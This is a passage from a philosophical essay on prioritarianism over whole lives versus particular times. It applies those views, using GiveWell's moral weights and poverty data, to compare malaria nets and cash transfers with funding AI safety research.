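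Adler also doubts that well-being divides neatly into moments. He finds it plausible that how well off someone is at a given time depends only on what is true at that time. If so, it is hard to say when a person receives goods like a long marriage or a finished book. Years of drafting may be tedious and still be part of what makes a writer's life go well.

### Suffering at a particular time

Dennis McKerlie, in *Justice and the Elderly*, thinks that old people in misery can have a claim of justice because of how badly off they are now, even if their earlier lives were good. He thinks whole-life measures leave this claim out. Suppose a health service refuses kidney dialysis to everyone above a certain age. If the rule applies to each generation in turn, it creates no inequality between whole lives, so someone who cares only about whole lives cannot immediately call it unfair. She could object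 that the money would do more good if spent on dialysis, but that is not an objection about justice.

Taking turns raises a similar doubt. While Mia is at 10, Jude is living twice as well, and the fact that his turn will come later does nothing for her then. McKerlie and Larry Temkin have used cases in which people change places to argue that whole lives are not all that matters. In a long debate that also includes Iwao Hirose and others, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls Temkin's case against the whole-life view decisive in *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003). Critics reply that such examples persuade us for other reasons, such as our dislike of one group serving another. Nobody serves anybody in the table, and being equal throughout still seems somewhat better than taking turns, but this judgement is much less firm than the one against fixed ranks.

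Egalitarians who care about particular times also have to decide which times to compare. Galanis and Veneziani, in *Equality of when?*, distinguish comparing people at the same date from comparing them at the same stage of life. Lippert-Rasmussen instead compares the best part of one person's life with the best part of another's, and the worst with the worst. McKerlie (1997), in *Priority and Time*, points out that prioritarians don't have to make this choice, because the weight of a benefit depends only on the recipient's own level when she receives it. In *Dimensions of Equality* (2001) he argues more generally that priority is easier to apply to particular times than equality is.

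A time-slice measure does not favour the present over the future. McKerlie says that, on such a measure, we should save resources to relieve one person's severe pain later rather than use them on someone else's milder pain today. Adopting the measure therefore does not by itself give a donor a reason to put present hunger ahead of a future catastrophe.

Adler thinks that defenders of the whole-life view can answer at least part of this criticism by changing how they calculate lifetime well-being. For example, they might count a year of agony as subtracting more from a life than a year of contentment adds. Relieving the teacher's pain would then be a large benefit to her, though it would get little extra weight because her life as a whole has gone well.

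McKerlie's own work suggests another reply. He imagines a choice between giving a painkiller to the person who is suffering most and giving it to someone in less pain whose present life is worse overall. Time-slice priority seems to favour the second person, but if relieving intense suffering is especially valuable, the first person should get the painkiller. A defender of the whole-lives view could accept this special concern for suffering without measuring overall well-being at particular times. This concern would support relieving a poor person's untreated pain or severe hunger before most other things, but it would give less support to a cash transfer that makes a tolerable life somewhat more comfortable.

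The argument about compensation also depends on how closely the parts of a life are connected. Parfit thought that personal identity consists in psychological links, such as memory and character, which weaken over time. If so, comfort at sixty may do little to make up for misery at six, which supports judging how badly off people are at particular times. But Parfit also saw that this view of identity could weaken the case for priority, whether based on whole lives or on present condition. If the unity of a life matters less, we have less reason to weight a benefit by anything else in the recipient's life, and more reason to consider only its size, as utilitarians do. McKerlie doubts that psychological links vary enough in an ordinary life to affect our judgements much.

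### When every life goes worse

One objection to time-slice measures is that they can favour an outcome in which everyone has a worse life. In another of Adler's cases, Sarah and Trevon could each have 10 in the first period and 20 in the second, or 13 in both. The second outcome lowers each person's lifetime total from 30 to 26, but someone who gives enough priority to the worst periods will prefer it. Under the Atkinson formula, this happens when γ is above about 2.5. Weaker priority is enough when the loss is smaller. For example, a logarithmic measure ranks 14.5 in both periods above 10 and then 20, although each person's lifetime total is one unit lower.

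The medical student who lives cheaply now for a better life later could therefore make the outcome worse, even if she gains overall and nobody else loses. Time-slice priority can rank an outcome lower even though everyone in it has a better life. This is harder to accept than ex post prioritarianism's implication that an option can rank lower despite giving everyone better prospects.

McKerlie says that anyone who cares about how people fare at particular times should weigh this against reasons concerning whole lives, which will often be stronger. This makes the objection less damaging, since the lifetime reasons will usually favour Sarah and Trevon's better lives. The objection still has some force, because giving any weight to particular times could change the verdict when the difference between the lifetime totals is small enough.

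### Mixed views

On the simplest mixed view, we accept both kinds of priority and weigh them case by case. McKerlie also describes a way to combine them in a single calculation. It first gives more weight to benefits that come when a person is badly off. It then adds up the resulting value in each life and gives priority to people whose lives contain less.

If the first step uses a square root, Mia's life is worth 6.3 and Jude's 8.9 when their ranks are fixed. If they take turns, each life is worth 7.6. This is the same total more evenly divided, so it ranks higher in the second step. If they are equal throughout, each life is worth 7.7, which ranks highest. This order fits the intuitions on both sides, which seems the best argument for a mixed view. But a mixed view requires the donor to choose two degrees of priority instead of one, and a strong enough priority in the first step would still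 favour the worse lives for Sarah and Trevon.

The philosopher Norman Daniels instead approaches differences of age by asking how a prudent person who didn't know her own age would spread a fixed share of resources over her life. He concludes that income should be roughly equal in old age and earlier in life, but that it can be fair to ration some life-extending care by age. McKerlie objects that a prudent person would spend money where it did the most good, which might leave very old people in misery if they were expensive to help. In any case, Daniels applies his test only once people's lifetime shares are fair. On most egalitarian views, the extremely poor do not have fair lifetime shares, so the test gives little guidance on what a donor owes them.

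### How the two adults change places

A simple way to apply each measure to the three-person example is to divide a person's loss from death by her level of well-being. The table shows the results, first using present quality of life, then using expected lifetime well-being when the risk of death is small. As before, the figures are illustrative, and only their order within each column matters.

| Person | Loss from death now | Divided by present quality | Divided by expected lifetime total |
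|---|---|---|---|
| Poor child | 31.5 | 63 | 0.97 |
| Poor adult | 17.5 | 35 | 0.54 |
| Rich adult | 36 | 40 | 0.50 |

The child comes first on both measures, but the adults change places. The measure based on present condition puts the rich adult ahead, even though the poor adult's present condition is much worse. This is because each year the poor adult would lose is also worse, and dividing the loss by present quality cancels this exactly. The ranking then depends only on how many years each person has left, and the rich adult has more. Dividing by the lifetime total instead gives the share of life still to come, which is slightly larger for the poor adult.

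Each unit of well-being counts 1.8 times as much for him as for her on the time-slice measure, and 2.2 times as much on the whole-life measure, which also reflects his shorter lifespan. So for people who are poor all their lives and die early, looking at whole lives strengthens the case for giving them priority.

The two measures give different results only in a narrow range of γ, though, from about 0.91 to about 1.23. Dividing by a person's level corresponds to a γ of 1, which is within that range. Below the range, the rich adult's loss counts for more on both measures, and above it, the poor adult's does. The order also depends on age. With γ at 1, a poor forty-year-old would come last on both measures.

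The choice of measure matters more for people whose fortunes change. Someone who lived well until sixty and then lost everything in a war may be as poor today as the poor adult. A donor who uses a time-slice measure would treat them alike, while one who uses a whole-life measure would give the poor adult more weight.

### What happens to people who die early

On a whole-life measure, a child who dies at two is among the worst off, whatever her parents' income. A poor child who dies at that age would have a lifetime total of 1, and a rich child, with a quality of life of 0.9, would have 1.8. Both totals are far below the 32.5 of a poor adult who lives to 65. If lifetime totals are valued logarithmically, saving the rich child counts slightly more ex post than saving the poor one (3.69 against 3.48), because she would go on to a longer and better life. By this measure, an AI catastrophe would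 leave many rich people among the worst off.

Some defenders of whole-life measures may want to leave out the first years of life, before a child's mind has developed much. Adler treats this as a plausible refinement. But leaving those years out would make the result even more sensitive to what we assume about very young children, since a child who died at two would have hardly anything left in their lifetime total.

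Time-slice measures have a more basic difficulty with death, because a dead person has no present condition. The principles that Adler uses to define the time-slice approach compare two outcomes only when each person lives equally long in both, so they leave open whether it is worse for someone to die at two than at 65.

One could treat the years after death as years at zero. This works with a square root but not with a logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. With the square root, survival raises a person from the lowest level on the scale, so it gets more weight than improving years he would live anyway. The cut in AI risk that is worth as much to the poor adult as the cash transfer then falls from 2.86 to about 1.4 percentage points. A measure meant to express concern for people living in hardship would therefore give less weight to relieving their hardship, relative to extending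 lives spent in it.

In a related example, John Broome compares two people who each live for sixty years with sixty people who each live for two years, with two of them alive at any time. If everyone is equally well off while alive, someone who judges each moment separately will find the two cases equally good. Broome thinks it is better for the same total amount of life to go to fewer people who live longer. His example also changes how many people ever exist, but it supports the more general idea that an early death is bad because of its effect on the person's life as a whole.

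Defenders of the time-slice view could say that being close to death makes someone badly off now. McKerlie mentions this idea, along with Frances Kamm's view that death is a special kind of harm and not just a loss of well-being. Neither idea would do much to distinguish the rich from the poor in a shared catastrophe, since everyone would be equally close to death.

### A fair innings

Many people think that someone who dies at thirty has missed out in a way that someone who dies at eighty has not. The *fair innings* argument, named after a batsman's turn in cricket, builds on this thought. Alan Williams (1997) writes in *Intergenerational Equity* that it reflects the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, traditionally seventy years. On this view, anyone who gets less has been "cheated", and anyone who gets more is "living on borrowed time". The argument concerns how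 people's lives turn out, not how much care they receive, so someone who had the best doctors can still have been cheated.

In an earlier version, which the philosopher John Harris set out in 1985, people who have not reached the threshold have equal claims to go on living, whether they are ten or fifty, and any years beyond it are a bonus. Williams, an economist, was more interested in how far a person would fall short and how much efficiency a health service should give up to reduce the shortfall. He also argued, in *Inequalities in Health and Intergenerational Equity* (1999), that length of life alone is not enough to base such judgements on. Poverty can then count when it ruins someone's health, as well as when it shortens her life.

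With a threshold of 70, the rich adult would fall 30 years short if she died now. The poor adult would fall 40 years short if he died now, and 5 years short even if he survived. Saving him would add 35 years towards a fair innings, while saving her would add only 30, because her last 10 years are beyond the threshold. He therefore comes ahead of her without any further priority weight. On Harris's version, their claims to survive are equal.

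### Bostrom's four ways of counting lifespan

The same choices affect Bostrom's argument that priority favours faster AI. He considers four ways lifespan might make one person better off than another. The table gives his conclusion about each and shows which of the three imagined people would count as worst off, assuming they live out their normal lifespans.

| What makes someone better off | Worst off of the three | Effect of priority on the best date for AI |
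|---|---|---|
| Having more years left | Poor adult, with 35 | Earlier |
| Having already lived longer | Poor child, with 2 | Pulls towards a later date |
| Having a longer life in total | Both poor people, with 65 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about seventy | Both poor people, who die at 65 | Significantly later |

Bostrom finds it implausible that someone has a stronger claim to treatment just because they have lived for less time. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who have the same genetic condition and will both die at thirty. The one available dose of a treatment would let either of them live to fifty. Bostrom thinks their claims are probably equal, as they would be if priority depended on total years of life. If either claim is stronger, he thinks it is the 20-year-old's, as it would be if priority depended on the years remaining.

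This is a good objection to counting only the years already lived, because both patients face the same short life. It gives less support to counting remaining years. If we feel drawn to help the 20-year-old first, this may be because there is more time to find another dose for the 10-year-old, though Bostrom's example rules out a second dose.

Bostrom expects that in rich countries people around eighty will have the shortest total lives, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and people of a hundred have already outlived most others. Most people are younger than eighty, and among them the older have shorter expected total lives. Giving priority to shorter lives therefore favours the old on the whole, and so favours earlier AI. In poor countries, many deaths in infancy make newborns' expected lives short too, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know the overall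 effect. This is a significant gap in an argument about the worse off, because most extremely poor people live in those countries.

The fourth way, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, holds that dying before about seventy is bad for a person but living much longer does not make her significantly better off. Old people would then have little to gain from centuries of extra life and little to lose from a catastrophe. The young could lose many of the years that matter most, and they would also count as worse off because they might never reach seventy. Both points favour waiting until AI is safer.

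He distinguishes this from a fair innings, which depends on how long people normally live. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be longer too, and someone who died at a hundred would have been cheated. On the full cup view, the extra centuries would still add little.

Bostrom thinks the full cup view is appealing mainly because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people value life well past seventy, even in poor health. But it doesn't refute the fair innings argument, because an 85-year-old's next year can be valuable to her even if someone who would otherwise die at thirty should have priority.

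Counting remaining years strengthens the case for faster AI but weakens the case for bednets. The poor child has 63 years ahead of her, so she would count as the best off of the three, and her net would get the least extra weight. Only the children whom malaria will kill have few years left, and nobody can tell beforehand which children they are.

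## How much worse off the extreme poor are

How much priority the worse off get, whether over whole lives or at a particular time, depends on how much worse off they are. In the stipulated figures, the poor adult has a lifetime total of 32.5 and the rich adult 72, a ratio of about 2.2. In statistics on real populations, the ratio between rich and poor ranges from less than two to more than fifty, depending on the measure.

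### What the statistics measure

Someone on the World Bank's poverty line consumes 3 dollars' worth of goods a day. Someone living comfortably in a rich country might consume 60 dollars' worth, twenty times as much. Many people live below the line. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 1,820 adults from poor households in Ghana and Kenya, whose households consumed an average of about 751 dollars per person a year, or roughly 2 dollars a day, after adjusting for local prices. These figures leave out health, safety, free schooling and how households divide what they have.

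Gaps in child mortality can be wider still. A child born in the country with the highest rate was more than 57 times as likely to die before age five as one born in the country with the lowest, according to a UN report quoted in Zimbabwe Now's *4.9 Million Children Die Globally as Sub-Saharan Africa Accounts for 58%*. WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, or 37.4 for every 1,000 births. Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia had more than 80% of the deaths but less than 60% of the births. Nine infectious diseases cause about 54% of under-five deaths in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026).

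Children's risk of dying before age five is 57 times higher in the most dangerous country than in the safest, but their chances of surviving differ much less. If 2 in 1,000 children died in the safest country, 114 in 1,000 would die in the most dangerous one, and a newborn there would have an 89% chance of reaching five instead of 99.8%. That newborn is only somewhat worse off if we judge by prospects, but if we judge by outcomes, the 114 children who die have had almost nothing, and there are 57 times as many of them as in the safest country.

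Life expectancy differs by a smaller ratio. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at about 54 years in Nigeria and 85 in Japan. These averages don't measure the quality of those years. Deaths in childhood also lower the average, so a Nigerian who reaches adulthood can expect to live well past 54.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI) measure deprivation more directly, with ten indicators of health, education and living standards. An undernourished member adds one-sixth to a household's score, and cooking with wood or dung adds one-eighteenth. People count as poor if their household scores at least a third. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion poor people among the 6.3 billion in 108 countries, including 51.4% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa. The total rose by 51.5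 million on a like-for-like basis, the first increase since the index began in 2010. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes part of the rise to population growth.

This index measures hardships that income can miss, but it can't show how much worse off a poor person is than a rich one. Anyone with none of the ten deprivations scores zero, whether she is a clerk or a billionaire. The index also counts a child's death in the past five years as a deprivation of the surviving household, but the child, who lost the most, is no longer in the data.

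In life satisfaction surveys, people rate their own lives. In the *World Happiness Report 2025*, average scores on a 0 to 10 scale were about 6.7 in the United States and 3.0 in Sierra Leone. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) uses this kind of data to compare doubling someone's consumption for a year with preventing the death of a young child.

The usual worry about such surveys is that people adapt to deprivation. Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been deprived may come to terms with it and take pleasure in small mercies, so their answers don't reflect how little they are able to do. A woman who never expected to learn to read may not think of illiteracy as a misfortune. The low scores in very poor countries suggest that adaptation is far from complete, but the true gap could still be larger than the reported one. It could also be smaller, if people in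 different countries use the scale differently.

### Combining the measures

*Equivalent income* combines several aspects of a person's situation into one amount of money. It is the income that she would find as good as her present situation if everything else, such as her health, were at a reference level. The average respondent in Ghana and Kenya would have paid 393 dollars over ten years, or about 39 dollars a year, to lower her risk of dying in that period by 5 in 1,000. If the reference level is the lower risk, her equivalent income is about 712 dollars a year instead of 751.

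Fleurbaey and other supporters of this measure like that it respects people's own priorities. But adaptation can affect priorities as well as satisfaction. If two equally poor people have the same painful hernia, the one who has grown used to it and would pay little for surgery will have the higher equivalent income.

In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow use a related measure to compare countries. It is the factor by which consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied for a randomly chosen American life to be as good as a randomly chosen life elsewhere, taking into account life expectancy, leisure and inequality. France had about two-thirds of American income per person but 92% of American welfare, because the French lived longer, worked less and had less inequality. In most poor countries, welfare is even further below the American level than income is,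 largely because people die younger.

Both measures give an amount of money or consumption, which a prioritarian has to convert into well-being before applying any extra weight for the worse off.

### A weight on money and a weight on well-being

That conversion uses the *elasticity of marginal utility*, η (eta), which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If one person consumes 3 dollars a day and another 60, an extra dollar does the poorer person 20^η times as much good. That is 20 times as much when η is 1, about 49 times when it is 1.3 and about 66 times when it is 1.4.

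Governments have used all three values. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, used 1.3 to weight gains to people with different incomes. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 when comparing present with future consumption, though it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The Treasury replaced the 2022 edition of the main manual in February 2026 (Dunton 2026, *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*).

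The value of 1.4 comes from American guidance issued in 2023 and since rescinded. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office rescinded its 2023 circular on regulation in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) did the same two months later for the companion guidance on federal programmes, reinstating the 1992 version. These decisions changed what American agencies do, but they are not evidence about how much good a dollar does.

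A priority weight applies to well-being, after this conversion. As before, the poor adult's priority weight is about 1.5, 2.2 or 4.9 times the rich adult's when γ is 0.5, 1 or 2. As an illustration, the next table multiplies the two weights to show how much more an extra dollar counts if it goes to the poor adult rather than the rich one, assuming that he consumes 3 dollars a day and she consumes 60.

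| η | No priority | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 44 | 98 |
| 1.3 | 49 | 73 | 109 | 241 |
| 1.4 | 66 | 99 | 147 | 325 |

Most of the advantage of giving money to the poor comes from the first weight, which utilitarians also accept. Some estimates of η may already include part of the second weight, because one method infers η from how steeply income taxes rise with income, and politicians may set steep taxes partly to give priority to the worse off.

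The money weight of 20 converts dollars into well-being, so it should not be applied to a saved life that is already measured in well-being. The poor adult would lose 17.5 in well-being by dying now, and the rich adult would lose 36. Multiplying the poor adult's loss by 20 would wrongly raise it to 350, nearly ten times the rich adult's. The poor adult already gets a priority weight because his low consumption has reduced his lifetime well-being, so multiplying by 20 as well would count the same poverty twice.

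The money weight is appropriate when the value of a life is first expressed in money. Redfern and colleagues derive a value of about 78,600 dollars per life from what respondents in Ghana and Kenya would pay to reduce their risk of death. Low incomes reduce that figure, and the money weight corrects for this. Weighted relative to someone on 60 dollars a day, the value becomes about 2.3 million dollars when η is 1 and 8.8 million when η is 1.4. The second figure is higher than the US Department of Transportation's lowest value of 7 million dollars.

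### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell has to make a similar conversion to compare cash with bednets. It sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1 and measures other outcomes against that (GiveWell, 2025).

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
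| Averting the death of a child aged one to four | 127 |
| Averting the death of a child aged five to nine | 134 |
| Averting the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Averting the death of someone over eighty | 12 |

Doubling the consumption of someone on 60 dollars a day takes twenty times as much money as doubling that of someone on 3, so valuing every doubling equally implies an η of 1. An older GiveWell spreadsheet uses a value of 1.44 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of consumption, which comes to 1 for each doubling.

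GiveWell adds no separate priority weight. The value of averting a death depends on the person's age, but not on how poor they are. Its age weights also show no sign of the special concern for early death that ex post prioritarianism implies. GiveWell counts a young child's death about 1.5 times as much as a forty-year-old's. In the three-person example, the poor child's loss is 2.5 times as large as a poor forty-year-old's with no priority weight, and 7.2 times as large with a logarithm. GiveWell also values averting a newborn's death less than averting a five-year-old's, whereas the logarithm would give the newborn's death far more weight.

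In early 2019 the weights reflected the personal values of GiveWell's staff, who put a child's death at 48 and an adult's at 85. After the survey in Ghana and Kenya, GiveWell raised both to 100. It then adjusted them by age, using a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors. GiveWell calls its current approach unsatisfactory because it rests on "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments" without a clear rationale.

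These choices strongly affect which programmes it funds. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates that 10,000 dollars could double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year or prevent two children's deaths from malaria. With a value of 127 per death prevented, the second option scores 254 and the first 15. The estimate leaves out the wider effects of cash on health and the local economy, but a doubling of consumption would have to count about 17 times as much for the two options to score equally. Giving priority to the worse off wouldn't make up the difference, because the children are very poor too and, judged by outcomes, those who would die are the worst off.

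### Asking poor households

IDinsight, a research organisation, carried out the survey for GiveWell between May and September 2019 in two counties of Kenya and two districts of Ghana. It identified poor households with the help of community leaders and a poverty questionnaire. About four-fifths of the sample was rural, and 44% could read and write.

Interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, then asked what respondents would pay for a medicine that lowered their own risk by 5 or 10 in 1,000. Parents also answered for one of their children. The main estimates use only the 63% of respondents who passed every comprehension check. Their answers imply a value of about $67,000 to $90,000 for an adult life, depending on which questions are used, and about 1.2 times as much for the life of a child under five. The central figure is more than double what researchers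 would predict using their preferred method of extrapolating from rich countries.

In another part of the survey, respondents made decisions for their community. For example, they might choose between saving six children while giving 1,000 dollars each to five families, and saving five children while giving the money to ten. On average they treated one child's life as equal to about 91 transfers, but this estimate is very uncertain. The figure was about 15 in Kenya and 201 in Ghana. The countries differ so much partly because 38% of respondents overall, and 52% in Ghana, would not give up a child's life for any number of transfers offered, even when these totalled 10 million dollars.

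Respondents also chose between saving people of different ages. They valued saving someone aged 19 to 40 about a ninth as much as saving a child under five, and the statistical model produced a negative value for saving someone over 40. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* says the negative value may be a sign that the method is unreliable. It also gives the weights the survey implied before GiveWell settled on 100.

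| Method | Death of a child under five | Death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights in August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| What respondents would pay | 143 | 118 |
| What they chose for their community | 318 | 167 |

Many respondents had trouble with small probabilities, which limits what the survey can show about AI risk. Only about 34% correctly said whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk of death. In a pilot, people would pay only about twice as much when the imagined vaccine was thirty times as effective. If willingness to pay were proportional to the reduction in risk, 393 dollars for a reduction of 5 in 1,000 would imply about 8 dollars for a reduction of 1 in 10,000. People asked directly about the smaller reduction would probably name a higher figure, but that would not necessarily mean they gained more from it.

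GiveWell later paid for pilots of updated methods, as its *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* explains. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that giving people time to think, checking their understanding more thoroughly and rewarding truthful answers did not make answers more consistent, and it recommends keeping the 2019 willingness-to-pay questions. About a quarter of respondents still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* adds that many of them gave moral reasons.

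These refusals are some evidence that poor people would want donors to save lives before raising incomes. They are weaker evidence for funding AI safety research, because interviewers asked about imagined programmes that saved particular numbers of children rather than a very small chance of saving everyone.

### Where the scale starts

Neither surveys nor income data establish where well-being reaches zero. This matters because priority weights in the Atkinson family depend on the ratio between two people's levels of well-being. If a life satisfaction score of 0 means a life with no well-being, the average score of 6.7 represents 2.2 times as much well-being as the average of 3.0. If a score of 2 means a life with no well-being, the ratio is 4.7, and anyone who answers 1 has a life that is bad for her overall.

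The same thing happens with consumption. Suppose that the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption and is zero at some daily level of consumption, the *zero point*. The table, again illustrative, keeps the rich adult's lifetime total at 72, with consumption of 60 dollars a day, and recalculates the poor adult's total for different zero points. The last column shows, without any priority weight, how many one-year doublings of his consumption would add as much well-being as preventing his death.

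| Zero point, dollars a day | Poor adult's lifetime total | Priority weight, γ = 1 | Priority weight, γ = 2 | Doublings equal to his life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 32.5 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 190 |
| 0.61 | 20.3 | 3.5 | 13 | 80 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 4.6 | 21 | 55 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 10 | 107 | 20 |

The stipulated quality of life of 0.5 corresponds to a zero point of about 7 cents a day. GiveWell's figure of 2.3 doublings of consumption for a healthy year implies a zero point of about 61 cents for someone on 3 dollars a day. If the zero point were 3 dollars, the poor adult's total would be zero, and with a logarithm or any higher γ the weight on his first gains would be unlimited. A donor would then put even the smallest improvement for him above almost anything she could do for the rich adult.

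A high zero point is hard to believe. If it were 2 dollars a day, the average survey respondent's life would be barely worth living. Yet these respondents would have paid more than half a year's consumption, spread over ten years, to lower their risk of death by half a percentage point. Redfern and colleagues estimate that they valued a year of life at 3.9 to 5.3 times their annual consumption, which implies a zero point of only 1 to 4 cents under the same logarithmic assumption. Nobody could survive on that, so it isn't a realistic estimate of the consumption at which life stops being worth living. The result still suggests that a quality of 0.5 isn't too high by respondents' own standards, though this is uncertain because they had trouble with small risks.

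Raising the zero point from 7 cents to 1 dollar increases the priority weight on the poor adult's gains but also roughly halves what he would lose by dying, from 17.5 to about 8.5. If the ex post version uses a logarithm, these changes cancel exactly, and his weighted loss from death stays at 0.77. But doubling his consumption for a year counts about 3.4 times as much as before. So if the extreme poor are much worse off than the stipulated figures assume, moderate priority gives a donor more reason to raise their incomes but no more reason to protect them from malaria or AI.

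A prioritarian could limit the weights by adding a fixed amount to everyone's total before applying the formula. Someone at zero would then get a large but finite weight. The amount is a further moral choice, and it affects the results for the very poor as much as the choice of γ does.

### Choosing the strength of priority

Adler treats γ as an ethical parameter that data about well-being can't determine. One way to choose it is to imagine a leaky transfer, in which a better-off person gives up some well-being and only part of it reaches someone worse off. With a γ of 0.5, a small transfer from the rich adult to the poor adult is acceptable if at least 67% gets through. The minimum falls to 45% when γ is 1 and to 20% when γ is 2. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022), a collection Adler edited with Ole Norheim, applies the approach to subjects such as taxation and health, where different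 values of γ can lead to different policies.

Other researchers survey the public. Questions about income usually measure both weights at once, since someone may favour the poorer person because money does him more good or because his gain matters more. Questions about health avoid much of this problem. In *Eliciting the level of health inequality aversion in England* (2017), Robson and colleagues asked 246 people to choose between programmes that would improve the health of richer and poorer groups. The median answer corresponded to a γ of 10.95, far above the values used so far, and implied that a health gain to the poorest fifth of the population should count six to seven times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth.

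The respondents were comparing groups whose healthy life expectancies differed by a factor of only about 1.2, so a weight of six or seven requires a very high γ. For lifetime totals of 32.5 and 72, the same γ would make a small gain to the poor adult count about 6,000 times as much as an equal gain to the rich adult. Probably hardly any of the respondents would accept that.

Some people reject priority altogether. Surveys have repeatedly found that many respondents do not even agree that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one, with nothing lost, makes a distribution more equal. Erik Schokkaert and Benoît Tarroux review such research in Adler and Norheim's collection. This disagreement makes a survey's average γ a poor substitute for a donor's own judgement, though it doesn't refute the Priority View.

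The English result also suggests that people may find it more natural to think in terms of weights than of γ. A donor could decide how much more a gain to the poor adult should count, given the gap between him and the rich adult, and then calculate γ from that weight. If she chose a weight of six, her γ would be about 2.3.

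## One choice worked through under each view

To choose between aid and AI safety research, a donor must combine any priority weight with the chance that each will work. One way is to find the *break-even risk reduction*, the fall in AI risk at which the two are equally good on a given view. The research is the better choice on that view only if it would lower the risk by more than this. The figures below start from the three imagined people and are only illustrative.

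### One claim against another

The net lowers the poor child's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. She would lose 31.5 by dying now, and the rich adult would lose 36. With no priority to the worse off, the adult's claim to lower AI risk matches the child's claim to the net when AI risk falls by about 0.09 points (0.1 × 31.5/36). Logarithmic priority replaces these losses with weighted losses of 0.97 for the child and 0.50 for the adult ex ante, or 3.48 and 0.69 ex post. The table gives the break-even reductions in AI risk, in percentage points, for the net and the cash transfer.

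| Priority | Net, against the rich adult | Net, against another poor child | Cash transfer, against the rich adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Ex ante, logarithm | 0.19 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Ex post, logarithm | 0.50 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

The middle column is constant because the weights cancel between equally poor children. The order differs in the other two columns. Ex post priority gives the highest figure for the net because it puts so much weight on an early death. The transfer is worth about 0.015 on both versions of priority, because it goes to a man who will probably have 32.5 anyway. The two versions differ because the rich adult would have only 36 if she died. Her loss therefore counts for 0.69 ex post instead of 0.50, and a smaller fall in risk is enough to match the transfer.

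These figures ignore what the person who receives the aid would gain from the research. That hardly matters when the fall in AI risk is tiny, but it matters a lot near the break-even. If AI risk fell by 0.5 points, the child would gain five times as much from the research as from the net, and she would have no claim to the net. Subtracting her own gain from the research puts the break-even against the rich adult at 0.047 points with no priority, 0.066 ex ante and 0.083 ex post. Against another poor child it is 0.05 on all three views. For the transfer, the figures become 0.9, 1.5 and 1.0.

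If a donor always satisfies the strongest single claim, giving priority to the worse off raises the break-even only from 0.047 to 0.05, because another poor child then has the strongest claim to the research.

The Competing Claims View has no formula for the strength of a claim, but it ranks enough claims to give nearly the same answer. Below 0.047 points, the first child has more at stake than the rich adult and is also worse off, so her claim is stronger. Above 0.05 points, another poor child has more at stake than the first and is equally badly off, so that child's claim is stronger. The break-even point is therefore between 0.047 and 0.05 points, if the donor compares claims one at a time and claims get stronger as the expected benefit grows.

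### Adding up the benefits

Someone who adds up benefits needs to know how many deaths the same money would prevent on each side. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. At that price, a billion dollars would avert about 243,000 deaths. Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955* gives an average of $5,000 per life for two malaria charities in 2022–2024, which would lower the total to 200,000.

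A billion dollars is a realistic sum for a very large funder. Coefficient Giving, which distributes money from the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, recently raised its 2026 allocation to programmes that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. It describes the increase as a one-off surge.

Suppose that all 8.2 billion people are like the rich adult. If the worse off get no priority, 243,000 children's deaths count for as much as about 212,000 deaths from AI. To prevent that many AI deaths in expectation, the risk must fall by 0.0026 percentage points. The next table compares this with the earlier figures. The "strongest claims" column includes the child's own gain from the research.

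| View | Net, against the rich adult | Strongest claims on each side | A billion dollars, benefits added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | 0.09 | 0.047 | 0.0026 |
| Ex ante priority, logarithm | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.0057 |
| Ex post priority, logarithm | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Competing Claims View | Above 0.09 | 0.047 to 0.05 | Above 0.0026 |
| Limited aggregation, no priority | 0.09 | Does not apply | 0.0026 to 0.047, depending on which claims are relevant |

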